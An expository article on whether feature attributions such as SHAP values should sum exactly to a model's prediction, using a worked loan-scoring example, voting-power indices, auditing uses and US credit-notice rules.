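# Should feature attributions sum exactly to the model's prediction?

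## What it means for attributions to sum to the prediction

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes several inputs, called features, and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. The attribution gives each feature a score for its part in that number, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Researchers began to build attribution methods because the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to work out the reasons for a result from their parameters. There are now dozens of methods, and two of them applied to the same prediction often disagree, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out.

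Many of these methods, including SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most widely used, produce scores that must add up exactly to the difference between two of the model's outputs. People usually state this rule as "the scores sum to the prediction", which is close but not exact.

### The baseline and the gap

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on three yes/no features: sufficient income, a clean repayment history, and collateral. One applicant has all three and scores 600. Explaining that score requires a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the lender uses an applicant who has none of the three and scores 500. The attribution divides the gap between the two scores, 100 points, among income, history and collateral, and assigns the baseline's 500 points to no feature.

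In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi allow the baseline to be either a single reference input or the model's average output over a set of cases. With the average as the baseline, the question is why this applicant scored higher or lower than applicants do on average.

Write f for the model, x for the input to explain, x′ for the baseline, d for the number of features and φᵢ for the score of feature i. The rule is then

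$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the baseline is an average, the average output takes the place of f(x′). Game theorists call the summation requirement efficiency, meaning that the whole total is distributed, not that the computation is fast. Its names in machine learning include completeness, used in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), and summation-to-delta, used in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), where delta is the gap between the model's output and the baseline output.

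*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, calls this rule local accuracy and writes it as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d. The term φ₀ is the base value, the output one would predict without knowing any feature, and it is easy to leave out when paraphrasing the rule. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which applies SHAP to tree models, says that the attribution values "should sum up to the output f(x)", but elsewhere describes another method's scores as summing to the difference between the expected and the current output. The second wording is safer because it accounts for the base value. For example, feature scores of 40, 30 and 30 are consistent with a loan score of 600 if the base value is 500.

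A method cannot divide the full 600 without a baseline if it also follows the null-feature rule, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof. If a lender's model gives every applicant 500 whatever the application contains, no feature changes the output, so all three must get zero. But three zeros do not sum to 500. With a baseline, the gap to divide is 500 − 500 = 0, so three zeros are the right answer.

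*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example of scores meant to sum to f(x) itself. It uses a simple model, a constant b plus one term for each of V inputs, and gives each input its own term plus an equal share of the constant, b/V. For the lender who gives everybody 500, that formula credits income, history and collateral with about 167 unearned points each.

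The problem is smaller for Bach and colleagues because they worked with image classifiers whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. Zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, and for models that output a probability they suggest subtracting 0.5 first. In effect they chose a baseline whose output is zero, which makes the gap between the prediction and the baseline output equal to the prediction itself. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend looking for such a baseline. For an image network, a black picture usually works because the network's output for it is near zero, so the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction, but a credit score has no natural zero of this kind.

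The model doesn't determine the reference input, so someone has to choose it. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, since that is the background of every picture. For DNA sequences they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

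### The value function, marginal contributions and interactions

Dividing the gap among the features requires knowing what the model outputs when only some of them are available. For any subset S of the features, the value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are available, minus the baseline output. In the loan example, v(S) is the model's output with the applicant's own values for the features in S and the baseline's "no" for the others, minus 500. So v is 0 for the empty subset and equals the gap for the full set.

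With income as a, history as b and collateral as c, the model behaves like this:

| Features available | Model output | v(S) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 0 | – |
| a | 520 | 20 | 20 |
| b | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 520 | 20 | 0 |
| a, c | 520 | 20 | 0 |
| b, c | 520 | 20 | 20 |
| a, b, c | 600 | 100 | 60 |

A marginal contribution is the change in v when one feature is added to a given subset. Collateral adds 0 to the empty subset, 0 to income alone, 20 to history alone, and 80 to income and history together. Collateral therefore has four marginal contributions in this model, and any single score for it has to be a summary of them.

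The last column gives each group's interaction term, the part of v that appears only when all the features in the group are present together. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. It equals v for the group minus the terms of every smaller group inside it, so a single feature's term is just its value alone. History and collateral together are worth 20 although each alone is worth 0, so their term is 20. All three features together are worth 100, and subtracting the 20 for income and the 20 for the history–collateral pair leaves a term of 60 for the full set. Adding the terms of all groups inside a subset gives back v for that subset, so the column describes the model's behaviour as completely as v does.

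Only 20 of the 100 points belong to one feature by itself. In a model without interactions, each feature would add the same amount whatever else was present, and these amounts would sum to the gap, so there would be little question of how to divide the total. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average. With interactions, making the scores sum exactly requires a decision about how to divide the 80 points that need two or three features at once, because a list with one score per feature has no separate line for them.

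The analyst chooses how to make features "unavailable," and Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common methods. The first substitutes the values of a single baseline, as above. The second averages the model's output over many reference inputs. The third, the conditional version, averages the output over the cases that share the applicant's values on the features in S. The second and third agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income and repayment history presumably are not.

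### The Shapley value

The best-known way to divide the gap comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how a group of players should share what they had earned together. The features are now the players and the gap is the earnings. Let the features enter one at a time, give each one its marginal contribution at the moment it enters, and average over all possible orders. Three features can enter in six orders:

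| Order of entry | Income (a) | History (b) | Collateral (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| a, c, b | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| b, a, c | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| b, c, a | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| c, a, b | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| c, b, a | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The Shapley values are 40 for income and 30 each for history and collateral. They sum to the gap because every order in the table starts with no features and ends with all three. Each row therefore goes from 0 to 100, so its contributions total 100, and so does the average of the rows.

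With many features it is more convenient to group the orders by the subset S that a feature finds in place when it enters. This gives the usual formula, in which N is the set of all features, |S| the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark the factorial:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i in a random order. For three features it is 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Income therefore gets 20/3 + 20/6 + 20/6 + 80/3 = 40, as before. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, unless the model has a structure that allows a shortcut, as decision trees do.

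Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The coalition consists of the players who arrive before that player in a random order, so all the pairs together get as much weight as the empty subset. Picking every subset with equal probability instead gives Banzhaf values, which need not sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

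Shapley proved that, for a given value function, the average over orders, now called the Shapley value, is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: efficiency; symmetry, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score; the null-feature rule; and linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of their scores.

The scores depend on the value function, which changes with the baseline. If the baseline in the loan example is instead an applicant with a sufficient income but no clean history and no collateral, the baseline score is 520 and the gap is 80. Income is the same in both applications and gets 0. History and collateral add nothing separately and 80 together, so they get 40 each. The model and the applicant are the same as before, and the new scores also satisfy all four axioms, yet income has gone from the highest score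 to zero. This is because the scores now explain the difference from an applicant who already has an income, rather than from one with nothing to show.

Changing how one treats unavailable features can have an even worse effect. Sundararajan and Najmi studied the conditional version, averaging over the actual training data. If no training case other than the input itself shares any of the input's exact values, as easily happens with continuous measurements, fixing a single feature narrows the average to the input alone. The first feature to enter then takes the whole gap and the rest get nothing, so after averaging over orders every feature has the same score. On a linear model of diabetes progression, with ten features and data on 442 patients, they report that adding a tiny amount of noise made all the scores identical, including those for body mass index and sex. These scores sum exactly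 but carry no information about the model beyond the size of the gap. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem cannot determine which Shapley value to use, and they seem clearly right on this point.

### Methods with an exact total and methods without one

SHAP scores are Shapley values for the conditional version of v, or approximations to them, and sum to the prediction minus the average output. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) adds up each feature's contribution to the change in output along a straight line from the baseline to the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these contributions sum exactly to the difference between the outputs at those two points. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) distributes this difference backwards through a neural network in a single pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach and colleagues) also works backwards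 through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer.

These methods can give individual features different scores that add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the attributions must sum to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the first input, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

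Plain gradients, which score a feature by how steeply the output changes at the input, need not sum to the change in output from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and the feature gets no credit. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and Banzhaf values don't guarantee this sum either. Banzhaf values also appear in practice under other names. For example, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework that classifies explanation methods by their underlying game theory, links RISE, a method for images, to the Banzhaf value.

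LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of the input, and its scores sum only approximately to the gap between the prediction and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee showed that weighting those copies differently makes the same regression compute exact Shapley values. Their weights are infinite for the fully masked and fully unmasked copies, which forces the fitted model to match the real one on both.

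The word "complete" can mislead because it has a second meaning. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. A footnote distinguishes this from the SHAP axiom. The loan scores of 40, 30 and 30 are complete in the SHAP sense because they sum to 100, but not in the ranking sense because history and collateral tie. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would order every pair but fall 94 points short of the total.

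## Deciding whether the scores are shares or measures of influence

Whether the scores should sum to the gap depends on what someone wants to learn from them. In the loan example, a lender may want to divide the applicant's 100 points among income, history and collateral. The scores are then shares and must add up to 100. But the lender may instead want to measure influence, meaning how much each feature can change the applicant's score. Without collateral the applicant would score 520, so collateral makes a difference of 80 points, although its Shapley value is only 30. History also makes a difference of 80. These two differences add up to more than 100, which is fine because the same points can depend on both features.

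Researchers who study voting faced the same choice decades earlier, when they tried to measure each committee member's power. They took a long time to notice that they were measuring two different things.

### The debate on voting power

A member's number of votes is a poor guide to its power. In 1958 the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could never affect the result, because the other members all had an even number of votes. Without Luxembourg, a proposal had either at least 12 votes or at most 10, and one more vote could not raise 10 to 12.

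Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, treated a vote as a game in which the winning side divides a fixed prize of 1 unit. They defined a member's power as its expected share of the prize, which they calculated with the Shapley value. In the 1958 Council, this is about 0.233 for each of the three large countries, 0.15 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. These shares sum to 1 because the members divide the whole prize.

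Lionel Penrose had already proposed a measure that involves no prize in 1946. He supposed that all the other members vote at random and asked how often a given member ends up on the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) work this out for the 1958 Council in *A Priori Voting Power*. The six members can vote in 64 ways. France is on the winning side in 42 of them and Luxembourg in 32, the half expected from luck alone. To remove the luck, Penrose's measure doubles the probability of winning and subtracts 1. France gets 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16, Belgium gets 3/16 and Luxembourg gets 0. This equals the probability that the member is decisive, meaning that the outcome would change if that member alone voted the other way.

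The six scores sum to 21/16, or about 1.3. In some votes several members are decisive at once, and in others nobody is. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz point out in *I-Power and P-Power* that the sum is still meaningful because it is the average number of decisive members per vote.

Few people noticed Penrose's work, and several later reinvented it, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*. The lawyer John Banzhaf did so in 1965, when US courts were deciding how to make every citizen's vote count equally. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome by voting differently. He rejected Shapley and Shubik's index because it treats legislators as players who want to maximise their "expected winnings". The sociologist James Coleman made a similar objection in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*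 (1968, published 1971), writing that in the usual case there isn't "a division of the spoils among the winners". A vote normally settles whether the committee will act, and the consequences of that decision don't depend on who voted for it. Coleman allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention where the delegations that back the winning candidate can expect rewards.

*The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker, 1998) named the two ideas P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, and I-power, a voter's influence over the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate the difference with a committee of three equal members. By symmetry, each member's P-power is 1/3 whether a proposal needs two votes or all three. But each member's I-power, measured as the probability of being decisive, is 1/4 if the vote must be unanimous and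 1/2 if a majority is enough.

They argue that confusing P-power with I-power led to errors. One came from the habit of dividing Banzhaf's scores by their sum, so that they total 1, and then treating them as shares of a fixed amount. Turnovec and colleagues give the example of a five-member committee with 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, where a proposal needs 9. If the largest member permanently gives up one vote, its probability of being decisive falls from 9/16 to 8/16. But its normalised score rises from 9/19 to 8/16 because the other members' combined score falls by more, so the member seems to gain power by giving up a vote.

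Another error came from adding the scores up. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis argued in 1999 that power indices make little sense for the European Union. They objected that, on the normalised Banzhaf index, four Mediterranean countries had a combined score of about 0.32 voting separately and 0.247 voting as a bloc, which would give them no reason to form one. Felsenthal and Machover reply in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000) that this would be a good objection if the scores were shares of a prize. But the scores come from probabilities of events that can happen together, so their sum isn't the group's influence. Before normalisation, the bloc's score is 0.355, which is higher than the sum of the four separate scores, 0.325.

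In a third case, R. J. Johnston used Banzhaf's scores to study European institutions. A critic complained that every party able to bring down a winning coalition got a full point, when the parties ought to share it. Johnston changed the index so that they did. Felsenthal and Machover consider the result incoherent because it applies a rule for splitting a prize to a count of who is decisive. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover places himself and Felsenthal "among the sinners" for the same confusion in their earlier work.

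Turnovec and colleagues disagree that each formula fits only one of the two ideas. They show that both formulas can serve as rules for dividing a payoff and as probabilities of being decisive. For the Shapley–Shubik index, members are lined up from most to least enthusiastic about a proposal, and the decisive member is the one whose votes bring the running total up to the number required. Every line-up has exactly one such member, so the Shapley–Shubik scores sum to 1 even when there is no payoff to divide. Their argument seems right, and it means that a formula's history doesn't settle what its scores mean.

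### Where efficiency comes from

Efficiency began as a rule about payments. In Shapley's games, the players earn something they can pass to one another, such as money, and v(S) is the amount that the members of S can earn together and divide as they like. The players bargain beforehand over who will get what. There was no convincing theory of how bargaining among more than two players would end, so Shapley wrote down conditions that any reasonable result should satisfy.

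If the players' shares add up to less than the total, someone could have the leftover money without anyone else having less. If they add up to more, there isn't enough to pay everyone. Economists call a division that leaves nothing over Pareto optimal, and Dubey, Neyman and Weber use that term as another name for efficiency in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. They call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but they drop it because they want to describe "the prospects of playing different roles in a game", and they work out which rules satisfy the remaining axioms.

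Sarpong and Commey trace the axioms of attribution to game theory and also to path methods such as Integrated Gradients. In path methods, the exact total follows from calculus and doesn't depend on dividing a payment. So an exact total may still be worth having when there is no payment to divide, but it needs a different justification.

### Whether features are paid anything

In the loan example, nobody divides the 100 points among income, history and collateral. The applicant gets the whole score, and the features don't bargain over it or gain from it. If their attributions summed to 90, the applicant would still get all 100 points. The original argument for efficiency therefore doesn't carry over to features. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, warn that several core ideas of cooperative game theory "may be irrelevant or misleading" for interpreting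 models.

Yet they also regard efficiency as the critical axiom, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. They recommend first choosing that quantity, such as one prediction or the variance of the model's outputs, then a value function that equals it when all the features are present, and finally a rule for dividing it. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier, related argument by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that the exact total is a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. This matters if people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely label.

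Karczmarz and colleagues reply that requiring an exact total makes the scores hard to interpret. They don't see why the order in which features arrive should matter, or why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). They prefer Banzhaf values, which are the average change in the prediction when one adds the feature. Their objection about order is weaker than it looks, because Il Idrissi and colleagues show that one can also define the Shapley value without orders, by sharing each interaction term equally among its features. Still, the applicant's 30 points for collateral don't correspond to any change that would actually happen.

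The gap is a real quantity even though no feature receives it. If the applicant's extra 100 points lower the interest rate, it is reasonable to ask what accounts for all 100. But Il Idrissi and colleagues go too far when they ask for efficiency from every attribution, because their reason applies only to someone who has chosen to explain the gap. A lender who wants to know how much the prediction would change without collateral needs a different quantity, 600 − 520 = 80, and one score gives it exactly.

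### Which practical questions need a total

In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to choosing an index for explanations, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) find no single best index and advise starting from the question. They recommend deciding first what should get a score (single features, groups of features, or just the number of features present) and then which properties matter. They suggest starting with counterfactuality, which requires the sign of a feature's score to match the direction in which the output changes when that feature is removed. Among the indices they compare, only the occlusion score is guaranteed to have this property for every model. Shapley and Banzhaf values have it if adding a feature always raises v. They suggest that occlusion may be the right choice for decisions about individual features, while Shapley or Banzhaf values may be more informative about how features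 contribute across all subsets.

Neither property is the right test for every use, as five common questions show:

| Question | Shares or influence | Does it need an exact total? |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a price or score difference belongs to each feature? | Shares | Yes |
| What is the effect of a group of features? | Shares for a subtotal of the gap, influence for the effect of removing the group | Yes for a subtotal, no for removal |
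| What would change the output? | Influence | No |
| Which features should we keep? | Influence | No |
| Does the model use a feature that it should ignore? | Influence | No |

The Shapley values of 40, 30 and 30 account for all 100 points, but so do many other sets of scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any fixed set of probabilities for the orders in which features are added gives scores with an exact total. If the lender always adds income first, then history, then collateral, the scores are 20, 0 and 80. A lender who uses scores to explain a price therefore has to defend how they divide the total as well as the total itself.

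History and collateral have Shapley values that sum to 60. Removing both lowers the score from 600 to 520, a drop of 80. If the lender treats the two as a single feature from the start, that feature's Shapley value is 50. All three numbers are correct. The 60 is the pair's combined share when the features are scored separately, the 80 is what the applicant would lose without both features, and the 50 is the pair's share when the only other feature is income. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across different groupings because regrouping changes the underlying game.

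They also describe the Owen value, which first divides the total among groups and then divides each group's part among its members. For the loan it gives income 50 and history and collateral 25 each, so the members' scores sum to the group's score as a unit. Under Penrose's measure, members' scores need not sum to the group's score. In the 1958 Council the scores of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three voting as a bloc would score 0.75.

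**Changing the output.** The simplest way to find out how changing a feature would affect the output is to make the change and run the model again. An average over many subsets of features can mislead here, even if it measures influence. In the committee of three, members are decisive more often under majority rule than under unanimity. But once all three have voted yes, a single member could block the proposal by switching under unanimity but not under majority rule. An applicant's features are already set, like those votes, so what matters is the effect of changing them from their current values.

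Choosing which features to keep requires comparing sets of features, and the sum of the scores is irrelevant. A ranking may not settle the choice either. In the loan example, income has the highest Shapley value, but every pair of features gives a score of 520, so history and collateral do as well together as any pair that includes income. Naudot and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking changes under a different index. Karczmarz and colleagues found that Shapley and Banzhaf values usually gave very similar orderings on tree models.

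**Finding a feature the model should ignore.** The null-feature rule is more useful here than the total, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three features in which v is 1 for the first feature alone, 1 for the other two together, and 0 for every other subset. All three Shapley values are zero because the positive and negative contributions cancel. They sum correctly to a gap of zero, but removing the first feature from the full set would raise v from 0 to 1.

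Scores that sum exactly can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider a model that adds two independent features of equal variance and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. They divide the variance of the output among the three features, using a value function that accounts for what each feature reveals about the others. When the correlation is 0.8, the unused feature's Shapley value is 0.16 of the total. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, also produces scores that sum to 1, but it gives the unused feature zero and the other two 0.5 each.

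## What an exact total gives an auditor, and how to check it

An exact total is most useful to someone who has to account for a whole amount, such as a price or a change in costs. It is also one of the few properties of an attribution that an outsider can check without knowing what the scores should be. But several common methods reach the right total even when the individual scores are badly wrong.

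### Accounting for the whole difference

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys a good from a foreign supplier. Its spending is the amount it buys times the price in foreign currency times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department determines how much the firm needs, the procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody at the firm controls the exchange rate. Managers want to divide the increase of 86 among the three causes, perhaps to decide on bonuses.

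One approach starts from the new quarter and undoes each change separately. With the old amount, spending would be 72 instead of 90, so the amount gets a score of 18. The same calculation gives 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. The scores sum to 130.5, 44.5 more than the actual increase. Each score correctly measures the effect of undoing one change, but together they are no use for setting bonuses. The Shapley values are about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, and they sum to 86. Integrated Gradients gives the same three numbers here because spending is the product of the three inputs. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for functions built from such products, only one exact method satisfies a short list of further conditions, such as the scores not depending on the units of measurement. They also show that this uniqueness fails for other functions,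 so it doesn't extend to machine-learning models in general.

The same reasoning applies to insurance premiums, Sundararajan and colleagues' example. Suppose an insurer charges a customer $900 when the average premium is $700. Exact scores divide the whole $200 difference among the features, in dollars. If the scores summed to only $150, the customer couldn't tell whether the missing $50 belonged to a listed feature or to something the insurer hadn't mentioned.

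An exact total also lets people add up the scores of a group of features and compare the sum with the rest of the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%, which leaves 57% for the individual atoms.

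In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to 12,563 photographs of skin lesions. Doctors often mark the skin with ink to show where to take a biopsy, and the researchers wanted to know whether a diagnostic network was relying on the ink. They trained a second network to find the inked pixels and examined those pixels' scores. If the scores of all the pixels sum to the diagnostic network's confidence, the rest of the image accounts for whatever the ink doesn't. The researchers could therefore average the ink scores over many images directly. A method without an exact total needs some rescaling first.

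The network gave more credit to ink on melanomas than on most other lesions, but Grad-CAM, a method without an exact total, showed the same for melanoma. Two networks with similar confidence had different distributions of scores, and Pfau and colleagues concluded that they would have to rescale each network's scores separately anyway. In their preliminary results, the best predictor of the network's mistakes was the percentage of top-scoring pixels that lay on ink, which depends only on the pixels' ranking. The exact total made the ink's share easy to define, but it wasn't what made the scores useful for predicting errors.

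The strongest practical argument for an exact total is that it can expose mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues explain why it is hard to test attributions against data. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels from a picture lowers the output, the network may be reacting to a picture unlike any in its training data. If the scores fall outside the object, the network may be using the background for good reason. They couldn't find a test that separated faults in the altered data, the model and the attribution method. Checking the sum is much simpler because it only requires running the model on the input and the baseline.

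A mismatch shows that something is wrong, and sometimes what it is. If a lender reports scores of 0, 40 and 40 for the applicant with 600 points and says that the baseline is 500, the scores add up to 80 when they should add up to 100. They fit a baseline of 520, the number of points an applicant gets with only a sufficient income.

Attributions can sum exactly even when the model is flawed. In a different version of the chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. A design flaw made the network treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond. Integrated Gradients divides up the full output whether or not the network is flawed, so checking the sum would not have revealed the problem.

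Il Idrissi and colleagues regard efficiency as the critical axiom. They give symmetry, linearity and the null-feature rule less weight because these govern only how a method divides the total. Those axioms therefore can't justify the value function, and no way of dividing the total can make up for a bad value function. They argue that SHAP appeals mainly because it decomposes a prediction, and less because of the particular averaging in the Shapley value.

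An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows that an exact total does little to protect against a poor value function. A model computes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ from two inputs that have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of, say, 0.5. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 the prediction is 2, which is 1.5 above the average output of 0.5. The conditional value function, which averages the output over cases that share the known values, gives Shapley values of 3.25 and −1.75. These sum exactly to 1.5, but x₂ is 0 and adds nothing to the output. Its score is negative because of the correlation. When x₁ is 2, x₂ is usually positive, so the expected output is 5, and learning that x₂ is 0 lowers it to 2. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe another value function that gives scores of 2 and 0, in line with the formula.

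The value function matters more than the rule for dividing the total. An exact total is therefore a weak safeguard, because the scores will sum correctly for any value function that equals the prediction when all the features are present.

### What US lenders must tell rejected applicants

United States law doesn't require an exact decomposition. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must give its specific reasons or notify the applicant of the right to receive them.

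The official commentary on these notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for a rejection. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

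A lender has to name the main factors in an adverse decision but doesn't have to attach numbers to them. The CFPB's sample notice is a checklist under the heading "Principal Reason(s)". The reasons must still be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that it is not enough to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

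The commentary allows various ways of selecting the reasons and describes two. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or below the average for all applicants. These two baselines can lead to different reasons. For example, an applicant's points for repayment history may be below the average for those who barely passed but above the average for all applicants.

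Both methods assume a scorecard on which each factor has its own points. The differences between the applicant's points and the average points for each factor then sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If the average is taken over all applicants, these differences equal the SHAP values of a linear model with independent features. When features interact, a factor has no points of its own, so the lender needs another way to find the principal reasons.

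Suppose the lender in the loan example rejects someone who has sufficient income but neither a clean history nor collateral. This applicant scores 520, and the baseline is a successful applicant who has all three features and scores 600, so the gap is −80. Removing either the clean history or the collateral alone from the successful applicant causes the whole drop. The Shapley values are −40 each, so both belong in the notice. If the lender instead changes history first and collateral second, history gets −80 and collateral gets 0. These attributions also sum to −80, but a notice based on them would leave out a principal reason.

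An exact total can help an auditor look for omitted reasons if all the attributions have the same sign. If four listed reasons account for 70 points of an 80-point shortfall, no other factor can account for more than 10. This limit doesn't hold with mixed signs, because an unlisted factor might have lowered the applicant's score by 40 points while others raised it by 30.

In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders using AI or complex credit models may not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons don't specifically and accurately reflect the principal reasons for the decision. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on decisions based on complex algorithms. Lenders no longer have that explanation of their duty, but the commentary still requires them to give accurate reasons.

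The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but the three principal changes do not affect the statement of reasons. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), they concern disparate-impact liability, lenders' discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

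State law may require more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. Even then, banks would only have to list the inputs, not divide the score among them.

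### How wrong scores reach the right total

The correct Shapley values for the original loan applicant are 40, 30 and 30. All the calculations in this table give the right total, but only the last gives the right scores:

| Calculation | Income (a) | History (b) | Collateral (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gap to income | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Single order a, b, c | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
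| Single order b, c, a | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| KernelSHAP, using only a alone and b alone | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| KernelSHAP, using each feature alone | 46⅔ | 26⅔ | 26⅔ | 100 |
| Exact Shapley values | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

Anyone who knows the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline can produce an exact total by giving the whole gap to one feature. Sarpong and Commey point out that when there is a gap, an exact total by itself guarantees only that at least one feature has a non-zero score. It determines a particular feature's score only if the applicant differs from the baseline in that feature alone and unchanged features get zero. For example, if only collateral differs, collateral must get the whole gap.

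**Random orders.** Many programs estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orders, since there are usually too many to try them all. Every order gives the right total, so the total is exact after one order, long before the scores are reliable. In the loan example, income contributes 20 in four of the six orders and 80 in the other two, so an estimate from one random order has a standard deviation of about 28 points. With 100 random orders, this falls to about 2.8. The total is exactly 100 in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the sample was large enough. A better check is to repeat the calculation with a different random sample and see how much the scores change.

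**KernelSHAP.** This is Lundberg and Lee's regression method, which finds the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs for different subsets of the features. A computer can't directly use the infinite weights on the empty and the full subset, so, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the method handles these two subsets as hard constraints instead. The regression has to match the baseline output exactly, and the scores have to sum to the gap. With v measured from the baseline, the problem is

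$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d = v(N),$$

where S runs over the remaining subsets, N is the set of all features, and the weight is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

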